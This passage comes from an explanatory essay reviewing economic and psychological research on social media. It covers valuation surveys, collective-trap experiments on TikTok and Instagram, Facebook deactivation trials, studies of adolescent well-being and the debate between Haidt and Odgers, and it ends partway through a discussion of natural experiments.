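In a simpler study published in 2019, Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered each participant, an American Facebook user, a single amount between $1 and $1,000 to stay off the site for a month, and carried out the choice of one participant in every 200. The median user wanted $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, though the estimates were too imprecise to show that the value had fallen. In a laboratory study, European students gave median values of €97 a month for Facebook, €536 for the messaging service WhatsApp and under €7 for Instagram.

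They also asked a larger American sample, this time hypothetically, how much money they would want for giving up whole categories of service for a year. The median answers for 2017 were $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $322 for all social media. *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, expresses doubt about the figure for search engines. The figure for social media is also odd, because a year without Facebook alone, at $37.76 a month, would come to $453. This may be because one sample consisted of Facebook users and the other of internet users in general, but it is still a reason not to rely on the hypothetical answers.

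Later estimates for Facebook are lower but come from far more people. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 53,083 users in 13 countries in 2022. The median valuation was about $31 a month, and $49 in the United States. It was almost the same for users whose main feed had never carried advertisements, which suggests that they bother people little or bring them something useful. Five of the seven researchers were current or former Meta employees, and only about 4 percent of the users who saw the invitation ended up in the sample.

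In *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues extended the method to ten services, including Google Search, YouTube and WhatsApp, by asking Facebook users to pick the most and least valuable items from lists. They estimated the services' total value at $2.52 trillion a year across 13 countries, about 6 percent of those countries' combined output, and found that poorer people gained more relative to their incomes. Both findings are strong evidence for a founder who argues that such services benefit people.

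### Quitting alone and quitting together

Each of these prices is for one person quitting while everyone else stays on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the value of Facebook by multiplying the price by the number of users. That method works for most products, because a person who doesn't own a dishwasher is no worse off when the neighbours buy one, but it is unreliable for a product whose spread makes life worse for people who don't use it.

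Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, published in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025, separate the two cases. Let *u*(1, *X*) be how well off a person is when she uses the app and a share *X* of other people use it too. Let *u*(0, *X*) be how well off she is when she stays off it, and let *p* be the price. The usual measure compares using the app with not using it, while everyone else carries on:

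individual consumer surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *p* − *u*(0, *X*)

The other measure compares using the app with a world in which nobody has it:

product market surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *p* − *u*(0, 0)

If a world without the app has a value of zero, the two differ by *u*(0, *X*), the effect of other people's use on someone who doesn't use it. Economists usually assume this effect is zero.

A student might find an app mildly unpleasant, as bad for her as losing $10 a month. If all her classmates use it and she doesn't, she misses invitations and jokes, which is as bad as losing $40. Her individual surplus is −10 − (−40) = $30, so she would turn down $25 to quit. If nobody had the app, she would lose nothing, so her product market surplus is −10 − 0 = −$10, and she would also pay $9 to have it removed from every phone on campus. Her choices are consistent, but a founder who looked only at her refusal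 of the $25 would count her as a satisfied user.

She is in a *collective trap*, where people use a product because others do, though they would prefer that nobody had it. Morrow's skippers were in a similar position when they all bought a net that left them poorer. Such traps can form gradually. If the cost of staying off the app rises in proportion to the number of classmates on it, this student holds out until a quarter of them have joined, when staying off costs her $10 (a quarter of $40), the same as using it. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, points out that a platform's earliest users typically like it, and that the share of trapped users grows as the platform does. A founder who surveys the first thousand users may therefore find enthusiasm that later users don't share.

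### The campus experiment

To find out whether this happens, Bursztyn and colleagues recruited American college students aged 18 to 30 in the summer of 2023, through a company that runs student surveys. After excluding people who failed attention checks or disowned their answers, they had 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users in one study, and 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users in another. The average age was about 21, and roughly seven in ten users were women.

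The students practised on a ride-sharing app and then went through three steps. In the first, each user chose repeatedly between keeping the account and deactivating it for four weeks for a sum between $0 and $200, until the researchers had narrowed the user's price to a $20 range. Everyone else would stay on the platform. The researchers said they would make a real offer to one student at each university and check compliance by visiting the profile and asking for screenshots.

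In the second step, the students learned of a possible mass deactivation, which would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up. All the other participants would be offered payment to deactivate, and about 90 percent were expected to comply. The users then stated how much they would need to be paid to quit as well.

In the third step, one participant chosen at random would decide whether all participants, including the chooser, deactivated for four weeks. The researchers promised to pay the others exactly enough to compensate them, so that the chooser would not have to feel guilty about imposing the decision. A student who wanted everyone off the platform then chose between that and keeping things as they were plus a sum of money. The largest sum the student would give up shows how much the shutdown was worth to them.

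| Users' answers | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when other participants are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average value of everyone quitting together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Share who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

About nine in ten users wanted money to quit alone, as the earlier research would predict. But the average user would have paid for the whole campus to quit. Non-users felt even more strongly. Among students not on TikTok, 83 percent would have paid for the others to leave it, and the average amount was $65. This is direct evidence that the product imposes an externality on people who chose not to use it.

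Applying the formulas to the averages gives the value of each outcome to a TikTok user, with a shutdown counted as zero. Staying on along with everyone else is worth −$24. Quitting alone is $55 worse, or −$79. Being one of the few still on TikTok after the others have left is worth about $39. Each student is therefore better off on the platform whatever the others do, but all of them are worse off than if nobody were on it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an informal agreement to quit would tend to break down. Around 70 percent of users still wanted payment to leave when everyone else had been asked to, and Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that helping users coordinate would be enough to get them off the platform.

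The evidence for TikTok is much stronger than for Instagram. Instagram users' answers varied so widely that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about −$20 to +$7, and the median user valued the platform's presence on campus at +$10. So more than half of the Instagram users in the study would not have paid to get rid of it.

The bottom row of the table comes from a survey question that did not involve money, and it reverses the order of the two platforms. Some of the difference may come from what the students were comparing, since a month's break on one campus differs from a world that never had TikTok. Between a third and three-fifths of the users in these samples seem to have wanted the platforms gone, depending on the platform and the question.

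### Doubts about the campus results

The students who took part were not typical even of students. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users agreed to join a study that might require them to deactivate, and people who refuse such a study probably like the platform more. Bursztyn and colleagues concede that this severely limits what they can say about the average student. When they asked the Instagram users who had refused the same survey question, 39 percent still preferred a world without Instagram.

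No platform was ever shut down on any campus. The survey company's panel covered only about 7 percent of undergraduates at the colleges involved, so the researchers were unlikely to reach the two-thirds target, and they acknowledge that their approach came close to deception. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of a shutdown at 45 percent on average. Those who thought it more likely were no less negative about the platform, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, students who expected never to be held to their answers could have used them to make a point, and each student had only a tiny chance of deciding the outcome for a whole campus.

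Bursztyn and colleagues also ran the same three steps on 272 users of navigation apps such as Google Maps, which are unlikely to cause much fear of missing out. Only 5 percent would have preferred a world without the apps, but the average valuation fell from $49 for quitting alone to $17 for everyone quitting, a drop of $32 that social exclusion can hardly explain. The researchers suggest that people may dislike big technology companies or seeing others on their phones. If valuations of TikTok and Instagram fell by a similar amount for reasons unrelated to exclusion, adding back $32 would bring TikTok's average to about +$8 and Instagram's to about +$26.

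This correction may well be too harsh. If people dislike watching their friends stare at their phones, that is a real harm of an app and belongs in its net effect, whether or not it counts as exclusion. The gap between the two valuations was also $21 wider for Instagram than for maps, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The safest reading is that students value quitting social media alone very differently from quitting it together. The conclusion that the average student would be better off without it is less secure.

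The four-week period can bias the answers in either direction. A month without TikTok may feel like a break, while leaving permanently would mean losing contacts and old photographs. But friends at other universities would have stayed on the platform, so a campus shutdown would remove only part of the pressure to use it. Instagram users estimated that 60 percent of their mutual friends on the platform were fellow students. The experiments also took place in the summer holidays, when students see less of one another and may need the apps more. A campus without TikTok would still have had Instagram, so neither study compares students' lives with a world without social media.

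Many of the people who gain most from these platforms were not in the sample. Older adults may use them more for news and entertainment and worry less about being left out, which the policy brief gives as one reason that broad bans for adults may not make sense. It also acknowledges that many of the students benefited. People who earn a living from an audience are harder to account for. If a hundred students would each pay $24 to be rid of TikTok for a month, their combined $2,400 is less than the $2,500 in sales that one other student would lose, though some of that money would presumably go to other sellers. Creators' and advertisers' gains need to be counted separately, as do losses to people who neither use the app nor took part in the experiment.

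A dollar is also worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. The median Facebook user wanted $57 a month to give up the site in Norway and $11 in Romania, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, but it would be strange to conclude that Facebook does five times as much for a Norwegian. A payment that a student from a wealthy family barely notices could cover a poorer student's food for a week, so an average in dollars gives more weight to people with more money.

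### Making it worse to stay away

A company that sells an ordinary product can win customers only by making it better or cheaper, but if people suffer from not using a product, the company can also win customers by making them suffer more. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which shows messages from other iPhones in blue and those from Android phones in green, so everyone in a conversation can see who doesn't have an iPhone. The policy brief adds that people without accounts can't see the comments on TikTok videos or full threads on X, formerly Twitter.

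A feature like this raises the individual surplus by making quitting worse, but lowers the product market surplus of everyone who stays out. In the earlier example, if a new feature raised the cost of being the only one off the app from $40 to $60, the student would demand $50 to quit instead of $30. A founder measuring the app's value by that price would record a $20 gain, although the student enjoyed the app no more than before.

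The same economists asked 500 American adults about other goods. Of those who owned a luxury-brand item, 44 percent said they would prefer a world without such brands, and 91 percent of iPhone owners said they would rather Apple released a new model every other year than every year. These survey answers had no consequences for the respondents, but they suggest that social media is not unique. Some of the researchers have a stake in the idea because they founded Nomo, a company that encourages people to spend time away from social media together.

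### Habit and self-control

Habit can make people's choices a misleading guide to what is good for them, regardless of what other people do. In a collective trap, even a perfectly disciplined person uses the app, because she would be worse off leaving while others stayed. Someone with a habit might be better off leaving on her own and stay anyway. She picks up the phone at midnight to check the time, loses forty minutes, and wishes the next morning that she hadn't. Revealed preference counts her decision to use the app but not her later regret.

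Bursztyn and colleagues asked Instagram and TikTok users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. On Instagram, 76 percent mentioned being left out and 11 percent mentioned addiction or a lack of self-control. On TikTok, the figures were 40 percent and 33 percent. TikTok depends less on friends and more on an endless supply of videos from strangers, so it makes sense that habit matters more there.

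A third of TikTok users also said that, of several options, they would most like to deactivate the app while every other student kept it. They could have done that for free on any day, yet only 8 percent were willing to do it for four weeks without payment. The researchers attribute the gap to the ranking question, which had no money at stake and didn't specify how long the deactivation would last. They may be right, but one would also expect this gap if people want to stop and find it hard.

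If people use social media partly out of habit, willingness to accept overstates the benefit. Suppose an app gives a user $10 worth of enjoyment a month, and she would need $30 to put up with the restlessness of the first weeks without it. She will ask for $40 to quit for a month, and $30 of that is compensation for breaking a habit the app created. A surplus calculation counts all $40 as a benefit of the app. The same method would assign cigarettes a large benefit, since a heavy smoker might want a great deal of money to go a month without one.

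The size of this distortion is hard to judge from prices alone. Of the 170 Facebook users in the 2022 survey who accepted a real offer of money to leave the site for a month, 57 failed to stay away and were not paid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some had underestimated how much they valued the site, but the result would be the same if they had wanted to stay away and lacked the self-control. A better test is to ask people their price again after they have been away, and users who had gone a month without Facebook did ask for less to give it up.

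## What studies of social media users find

The price a user puts on an app doesn't show whether she would feel better without it. To find out, researchers ask people about their mood, worries, sleep or satisfaction with life, and then compare heavy users of social media with light users and non-users. They have made this comparison hundreds of times, but it is much weaker evidence than it seems.

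### Why correlations mislead

If teenagers who spend four hours a day on social media are sadder than those who spend one, the apps may have made them sad. But a girl who has fallen out with her friends may also spend her evenings scrolling because she has nobody to go out with. A survey that only compares heavy and light users can't distinguish this *reverse causation* from harm done by the apps. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* (Hall, 2024), a review by a sceptic about the harm, cites research on 84,000 people in Britain whose well-being tended to drop before their use of social media rose. In a few adolescent age groups, heavier use also came before a drop in well-being, so the two may feed each other. The evidence that stressed people turn to social media is inconsistent, according to *Rethinking social media metrics*.

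A third factor can also produce the correlation. Hall describes a study of more than 12,000 British adolescents in which those with less support from their families used social media more. Family troubles were much more strongly linked to unhappiness than social media use was, and social media use didn't predict later changes in how the adolescents felt.

Most surveys also rely on people's own estimates of their hours. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health* reports that adolescents in the English city of Bradford estimate they spend nearly 3.5 hours a day on social media. Hall, drawing on studies that measured use directly, puts the figure for adolescents and young adults at between 2 and 2.5 hours. These are different groups, so the gap may not all be error. But if unhappy teenagers overestimate their hours more than cheerful ones do, a survey will show a link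 between hours and unhappiness even where none exists. Random errors make a real link look weaker.

Researchers then have to choose how to run the analysis, including whether to count television as screen time and which of a dozen questions about mood to use. Some of these choices can remove the effect they are looking for. If an app harms teenagers by keeping them awake, a researcher who compares only teenagers who sleep equally long will find no harm. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran thousands of defensible versions of the analysis on three surveys covering 355,000 adolescents. Hall reports that screen use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

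### Paying people to leave Facebook

An experiment avoids most of these problems. If researchers choose at random who quits social media, those who quit and those who don't will on average have similar friendships, families and moods, so any later difference between them must come from quitting or from chance.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020) recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. About 61 percent would do it for less than $102. The researchers paid a random selection of these people to deactivate and let the others keep using Facebook.

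People who left the platform gained about an hour a day. They spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends, and didn't move the freed time to other websites. They also reported feeling better, by 0.09 *standard deviations* (SD). The SD measures how widely scores are spread, and researchers use it as a common unit for results from different questionnaires. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.09 SD would take someone from the middle of the range to above about 54 percent of people, compared with 84 percent for an improvement of 1 SD.

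The quitters also knew less about the news, by 0.19 SD, and their political views became less polarised, by 0.16 SD. Anyone estimating Facebook's net effect has to put a value on both changes and on the slight gain in happiness. Someone who cares mostly about an informed electorate could reasonably conclude that the month off did more harm than good.

Several weeks after the experiment, the people who had left Facebook were still using it over a fifth less than the others, and the price they wanted for another period without it had fallen by up to 14 percent. So the price people ask while they are still using the site seems to overstate its value to them, but only modestly, and a founder could fairly point out that most of the stated value remained.

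### Six weeks off before the 2020 election

In November 2026, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues published two far larger experiments in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They had set out the full design in a working paper with the same title (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). Meta placed invitations at the top of users' feeds, and the researchers kept 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off it for the first week only. Because both groups were asked to quit, people were less likely to report feeling better merely because they thought the researchers expected it. The comparison group's week away also means that the results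 measure the effect of five extra weeks.

Afterwards the participants answered three questions about how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The long break improved the combined score by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. On average, this is as if about 4 people in every 100 had said that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The working paper's benchmarks, most of them from the same participants, help to show how small that is:

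| Difference | Size in SD | Where it would put someone who started at the 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Off Instagram for six weeks instead of one | 0.041 | 51.6 |
| Off Facebook for six weeks instead of one | 0.060 | 52.4 |
| Off Facebook for four weeks in 2018 | 0.09 | 53.6 |
| Earning $50,000–$100,000 instead of less than $50,000 | 0.16 | 56.4 |
| Average psychological treatment, from 419 trials | 0.27 | 60.6 |
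| Worsening distress among Americans aged 18–24, 2008–2022 | 0.37 | 35.6 |
| Being a Republican instead of a Democrat | 0.48 | 68.4 |

Leaving Facebook had about 22 percent of the benefit of the average psychological treatment, and leaving Instagram had about 15 percent. These benefits are small, but quitting is free and only requires people to stop doing something, so it might still be worthwhile.

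The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the Instagram result is less certain. If leaving Instagram did nothing, a difference that large would appear by chance about 1.6 percent of the time. But the researchers tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by luck. After they corrected for this, the figure rose to 14 percent, well above the 5 percent limit they had set in advance.

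People over 35 account for most of the Facebook effect, and women aged 18 to 24 for most of the Instagram effect. Those young women improved by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for men and for older women were less than half as large and could have been zero. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers hadn't planned to divide people this way, and the differences between the four groups were just within the range chance could explain.

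Another reason for the small effects is that most people switched to other apps. Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that leaving Instagram cut their time on it by 20 minutes a day but didn't reduce their total time on apps. Leaving Facebook freed 37 minutes a day, of which 28 went to other apps. The experiments therefore compared using a platform with giving it up while still having TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and others. That is the right comparison for a decision about Instagram alone, but it may badly understate what people would gain or lose by giving up all social media.

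Fewer than 1 percent of the people Meta invited finished the study. It excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave the platforms, so people strongly attached to them are missing. Several researchers worked at Meta, but the academics took no pay, had the final say over the analysis and the text, and had an agreement that Meta could not block publication.

Allcott and colleagues also used their data to test the correlational methods that most of the field relies on. They analysed the same people as if there had been no experiment, first by comparing heavy and light users and then by following individuals over time. Both methods erred in unpredictable directions, sometimes suggesting harm where the experiment found benefit, or the reverse. This counts equally against correlational studies that find harm and those that find none.

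Earlier experiments had found larger effects. The seven that kept people off social media for at least a week had an average effect of 0.11 SD, and one with only 140 participants reported 0.47 SD. Small trials often overestimate effects because chance affects their results more and because journals prefer striking findings.

### Asking people to cut down

Most people who worry about their phones set a limit, such as half an hour a day, rather than trying to quit. An influential 2018 experiment by Melissa Hunt and colleagues suggested that this works. Students who limited Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram to 10 minutes each a day became less lonely, and those who had been most depressed became less depressed.

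Andrea Howard, a psychologist at Carleton University, and her students tried to reproduce the finding that limiting social media use improves well-being, in four experiments published in *Clinical Psychological Science*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being*, the first three had 644 participants, all iPhone users under 30 who spent nearly three hours a day on social media. The researchers asked randomly selected participants to cut down for three weeks, generally to 30 minutes a day. Their depression, anxiety, loneliness and life satisfaction didn't improve compared with people who carried on as normal. In the fourth experiment, with 229 people, Howard's team relaxed the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders, and again found no improvement.

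Hardly anyone kept to the limits. In the first three experiments, researchers asked 346 people to cut down, and only 10 percent stayed under half an hour a day for even one week. More than half of those with the one-hour limit never met it in the 21 days. The experiments therefore give good evidence that telling young adults to use their phones less does little, but almost no evidence about the effects of actually using them less.

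Even if every participant had followed the instructions, the experiments were too small to reliably detect an effect of the size Allcott and colleagues measured. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, researchers need about 8,700 people in total for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 SD. With 229 people, they can reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 SD or more, which is larger than the average effect of psychological treatment.

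Limits seem to work better for people who already feel bad. PsyPost's *Experiment finds limiting social media use can reduce mental health issues* describes a trial in which distressed young people cut their use to an hour a day for three weeks. They became less depressed and anxious and slept better. Dolan (2026), in *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness*, reports that the same limit made young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety less lonely. These participants may have had more reason to stick to the limit than Howard's volunteers. Howard thinks people who want to change their habits may benefit from a plan and continued support.

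### One week off

Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (*JAMA Network Open*), found that young adults' symptoms of depression had fallen by 24.8 percent, anxiety by 16.1 percent and insomnia by 14.5 percent after a week of cutting down on five platforms. The improvements were around 0.4 standard deviations, several times what Allcott and colleagues found over five weeks.

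This study was not randomised. All 373 participants answered questions for two weeks, and then 295 of them chose to try the break. The researchers compared those 295 people with themselves a week earlier, so the measured effect of the break includes anything else that changed in that week. The participants also knew what the study was about and were paid up to $150 for taking part.

Scores improved most among the most depressed, halving for the 18 people with moderately severe depression and barely changing for the 153 with none. Calvert and colleagues suggest that people with more symptoms may gain most from a break. This may be true, but people who score unusually badly once tend to score closer to their normal level the next time, whatever they do in between. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and only a control group can separate it from a real benefit.

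The participants also rated their mood and anxiety on their phones every day, and these ratings didn't change significantly. Loneliness didn't change either. The break reduced use of the five platforms from 1.9 hours a day to half an hour, though about two-thirds of the participants still opened Instagram. Calvert and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group, and the study is best read as a reason to run a randomised trial.

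### What the pooled experiments show

Analyses that combine many experiments have reached conflicting conclusions. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University in Florida, pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect "statistically no different than zero", according to The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025). Critics objected that seven of the experiments hadn't asked anyone to cut down on social media. They removed those seven, sorted the rest by length and concluded that cutting down helps. Another psychologist, Mitch Prinstein, told The Star that breaks were free, simple and quick to bring improvement.

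*Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, which pools randomised trials, also supports cutting down. But PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* describes a review that found no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction, and no advantage to staying away for four weeks rather than one.

These findings conflict less than the headlines suggest. If the true average benefit is about 0.05 or 0.1 SD, pooling mostly small experiments will sometimes give an average distinguishable from zero and sometimes not, depending on which experiments the reviewer includes. In this field, "no different than zero" usually means that the researchers couldn't rule out zero.

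### Adolescents

The experiments recruited mostly adults, while the public argument is mainly about children. The research company Savanta (2026) ran a study for the British government in which teenagers aged 13 to 17 tried restrictions such as a 15-minute daily limit, but it was a qualitative study of their experiences and didn't estimate an effect on mental health. Numerical estimates for children have had to come mainly from surveys that follow the same children for several years. Two very large ones attracted attention in January 2026.

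Ben Singh of Adelaide University and colleagues used data on 100,991 Australian pupils, collected between 2019 and 2022. HealthDay's *Moderate Social Media Use Tied to the Best Well-Being Outcomes in Teens* (2026) describes a U-shaped pattern, in which moderate users did best and both heavy users and non-users did worse. Among girls in grades 7 to 9, the heaviest users had 3.13 times the odds of low well-being that moderate users had. If 10 in 100 moderate users had low well-being, odds about three times as high would mean that roughly 25 in 100 of the heaviest users did.

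Using no social media looked just as bad for some older pupils. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) reports that in grades 10 to 12, non-users' odds of low well-being were 3.00 times those of moderate users among boys and 1.79 times among girls. In years 4 to 6, however, girls who used no social media had the highest well-being, according to Scimex's *Is social media bad for teen mental health?*

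Adelaide University's *Social media sweet spot for Aussie teens* puts moderate use at up to 12.5 hours a week, which is generous because the researchers counted only the hours between 3 and 6 p.m. on weekdays (Reason, 2026). There are 15 such hours in a week, so a "moderate" user could be on social media for two and a half hours of every three, and a "non-user" could be online from six until midnight. Sixteen-year-olds who do avoid social media are also unusual, and some may have few friends to talk to there. Singh and colleagues warn that their findings are observational.

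The second study, from the University of Manchester, is more informative about causes because the researchers followed the same 25,000 children, aged 11 to 14, for three school years and examined what happened after their use changed. Pupils who increased their use of social media or gaming did not have more symptoms of anxiety or depression the following year, whether they chatted with friends or scrolled passively.

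Techdirt, a technology blog openly hostile to the case against social media, treats the two studies as refuting that case. The Manchester result is good evidence that more hours don't cause lasting depression in the typical early teenager. But surveys a year apart can miss harm that comes and goes within weeks. They also compare pupils with one another, or with their own earlier answers, so they cannot detect harm that falls on a whole class at once. In a collective trap, for instance, a pupil who cuts down alone may feel no better because everybody else is still on the app.

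### The dispute between Haidt and Odgers

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, think social media is a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health, especially among girls. Przybylski and Ferguson think the evidence doesn't support this, as does Candice Odgers of the University of California, Irvine.

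Twenge's best evidence is the timing. Walsh, Regan and colleagues (2024) summarise her work on American surveys, the largest of which covered 1.1 million adolescents. From 2010 onwards, as smartphones spread, well-being fell, symptoms of depression became more common and suicides rose. Sceptics accept that there was a decline but question its cause. In a 2024 review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, Odgers argued that researchers have looked for the large effects he describes and found small, mixed or no associations. She added that young people who already have problems may use the platforms more, and that economic hardship and violence are among the other possible causes. Many things changed in America after 2010, so timing alone can't show which of them contributed to the decline.

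The sceptics rely most on the small size of the correlations. Besides the figure of 0.4 percent, Hall cites a combined analysis of 226 studies with 275,728 participants, which found an average correlation of 0.01 between social media use and well-being. Haidt and Twenge reply that such figures mix boys with girls and, in Orben and Przybylski's case, social media with television and gaming. For girls and social media alone, they found correlations with poor mental health of up to about 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 is several times larger, but it would still leave about 96 percent of the variation in girls' mental health unexplained, and it may partly reflect unhappy girls spending more time online.

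The experiments support Haidt and Twenge on the direction of the effect, which was largest for young women on Instagram. But for people aged 18 to 24, the estimated effect of leaving Instagram was only about 17 percent as large as the rise in that group's distress between 2008 and 2022. Allcott and colleagues warn that even this comparison is loose, because five weeks without an app is very different from growing up without it.

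Haidt's most interesting reply is that experiments on individuals test the wrong thing. If social media has replaced the time that teenagers used to spend together, a teenager who quits alone will have no one to spend that time with. Facebook reached whole campuses at once when it arrived at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, and a study cited by Allcott and colleagues found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD. That is hardly larger than the effect of quitting alone. Haidt's reply is logically sound, but it means he needs evidence from whole schools or countries to support his claim, since he can't use the experiments on individuals when they find harm and dismiss them when they don't.

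Some of the disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Haidt thinks that waiting for proof risks another generation's health, and that children lose little by staying off social media. Odgers worries that blaming phones will draw attention and money away from other causes of distress. People could agree on all the findings and still disagree about this. The sceptics are right that nobody has shown social media to be the main cause of the decline, but they go too far if they infer that it harms nobody.

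### How a small average can hide large harm

An improvement of 0.06 SD from quitting is an average, and very different effects on individuals can produce it. Every user might improve by 0.06 SD, which few of them would notice. Or 6 percent of users might improve by a full SD and the other 94 percent not at all. Or 10 percent might improve by 1.5 SD while the other 90 percent felt 0.1 SD worse without the app:

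(0.10 × 1.5) − (0.90 × 0.1) = 0.06

In the last case, the app is mildly good for nine out of ten users and terrible for the tenth. The invented app also has this pattern.

An experiment can't directly show whether a minority of users is badly affected, because nobody can observe the same person both quitting and not quitting in the same month. Researchers can only divide people into groups and compare the averages, which works if they guess the right groups. Allcott and colleagues found in 2018 that people who had felt worse at the start gained more from leaving Facebook. In the larger 2020 experiments, they found no clear difference between happier and unhappier users, or between heavy and light ones. So if a badly affected minority exists, neither starting mood nor hours of use reliably identifies it.

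How people use the apps may be more informative than how long they use them. In Calvert and colleagues' sample, time on social media correlated only weakly with symptoms (0.15 or less). Scores on a questionnaire about problematic use, which covers things like compulsion and distress, correlated at 0.48 with depression. Hall thinks such questionnaires are close to circular, because people can hardly report an addiction to their phones without also reporting that they feel bad. This is a serious objection, and it leaves researchers without a good way to count the people in trouble.

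The link between social media use and well-being also depends on the user's circumstances. Hall cites an eight-year study in which social media use was associated with greater depression among adolescents who had uninvolved parents or poor self-control. Other researchers have found that people with plenty of friends do better when they use social media more. If both findings are right, these opposite correlations partly cancel out in a survey of everybody, leaving the tiny correlation that the sceptics cite.

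Even an effect that is equally small for everyone can matter when many people use the product. Suppose 10 percent of an app's million users are distressed enough to need treatment, and quitting would lower everyone's distress score by 0.06 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the share needing treatment would fall to about 9 percent, and some 10,000 fewer people would need it. The Bradford researchers similarly estimated from their own survey that a three-hour daily limit could prevent up to 13 cases of serious anxiety and depression symptoms per school, if heavy use causes them.

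Outside researchers rarely have enough participants to study a badly affected minority. With Meta's help, Allcott and colleagues had more than 30,000, and still couldn't say with confidence whether young women really differed from everyone else. A platform with hundreds of millions of users could run a larger version of the same experiment and look at its most distressed users separately, so its owners have less excuse than anyone for relying on the average effect.

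## Adding up the benefits and harms of the internet

Even a perfect experiment on a platform's users would not show how the platform affects a society. To get from the experiment's result to a national total, a researcher has to assume that the effect on a million people is a million times the effect on one. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) think this assumption fails for social networks, which they describe as *complex systems*. The parts of such a system affect one another so strongly that nobody can predict the whole by adding them up.

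Their main illustration is an electricity grid. Researchers suspect that surges in demand cause blackouts, and test this by sending surges to randomly chosen substations. Suppose the grid has 1,000 substations and collapses if more than 100 surge at once. In a trial with 20 surges, the rest of the grid compensates and there is no blackout. In a trial with 200, the whole grid blacks out, including the 800 substations that had no surge. In both trials, the substations with surges fare the same as those without, so comparing them suggests that surges are harmless, even though surges caused the blackout in the second trial.

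How a teenager feels after leaving an app depends partly on whether their friends leave too. The groups in an experiment also influence each other. If researchers switch off the recommendation algorithm in one person's feed, she still sees posts that her friends found through it and passed on. To avoid this, a trial would have to put her friends and family in the same group as her, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no trial that has done so.

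Harm can also outlast its cause, so removing the cause may not reveal the harm it did. A power grid brought down by high demand doesn't come back when demand falls. Scientists call this dependence on past states *hysteresis*. Someone who stops using the language app Duolingo for a week stays about as fluent as before, even if the app taught her the language. Likewise, political opinions that formed over ten years on Facebook probably won't disappear in six weeks away from it. Short trials can even make a harmful product look beneficial. A two-week trial would make cigarettes look healthy, because smokers who quit for that long become irritable and gain weight.

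This helps to explain why experiments disagree. Leaving Facebook reduced polarisation in the 2018 American experiment, but in an ethnically divided society it increased hostility towards other groups. The explanation is a little too convenient, though, because anyone convinced that social media is ruinous can use it to dismiss every disappointing experiment as too short or too small. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that the errors may change the direction of a result as well as its size, so complexity alone gives no reason to think the true effect is worse than the measured one. They also accept that experiments on individuals are useful to a person wondering whether to take a break from social media, because she too would still be living among people who use it.

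### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Economists cannot randomly give social media to some societies and withhold it from others, so they look for chance events that had a similar effect. Sabatini's review of these *natural experiments* describes a hypothetical case in which some towns get fast internet and others don't, merely because of where they are. Researchers have used differences in access caused by telephone networks laid out between the world wars, undersea cables and technical faults. The method can measure effects on everyone in a place, including people who never go online. It is harder to use for social media, which spread when most places already had broadband.

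Facebook's first two years are an exception. It began at Harvard in February 2004, required a college email address, and admitted colleges in groups before opening to the public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combines its arrival dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008. By September 2005 about 85 percent of students at colleges with access had a profile, so each arrival changed nearly a whole campus at once. Few similar services existed, so the baseline is close to life without social media, unlike the baseline in later experiments.

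The calculation is called *difference-in-differences*:

effect = (change where Facebook arrived) − (change where it had not yet arrived)

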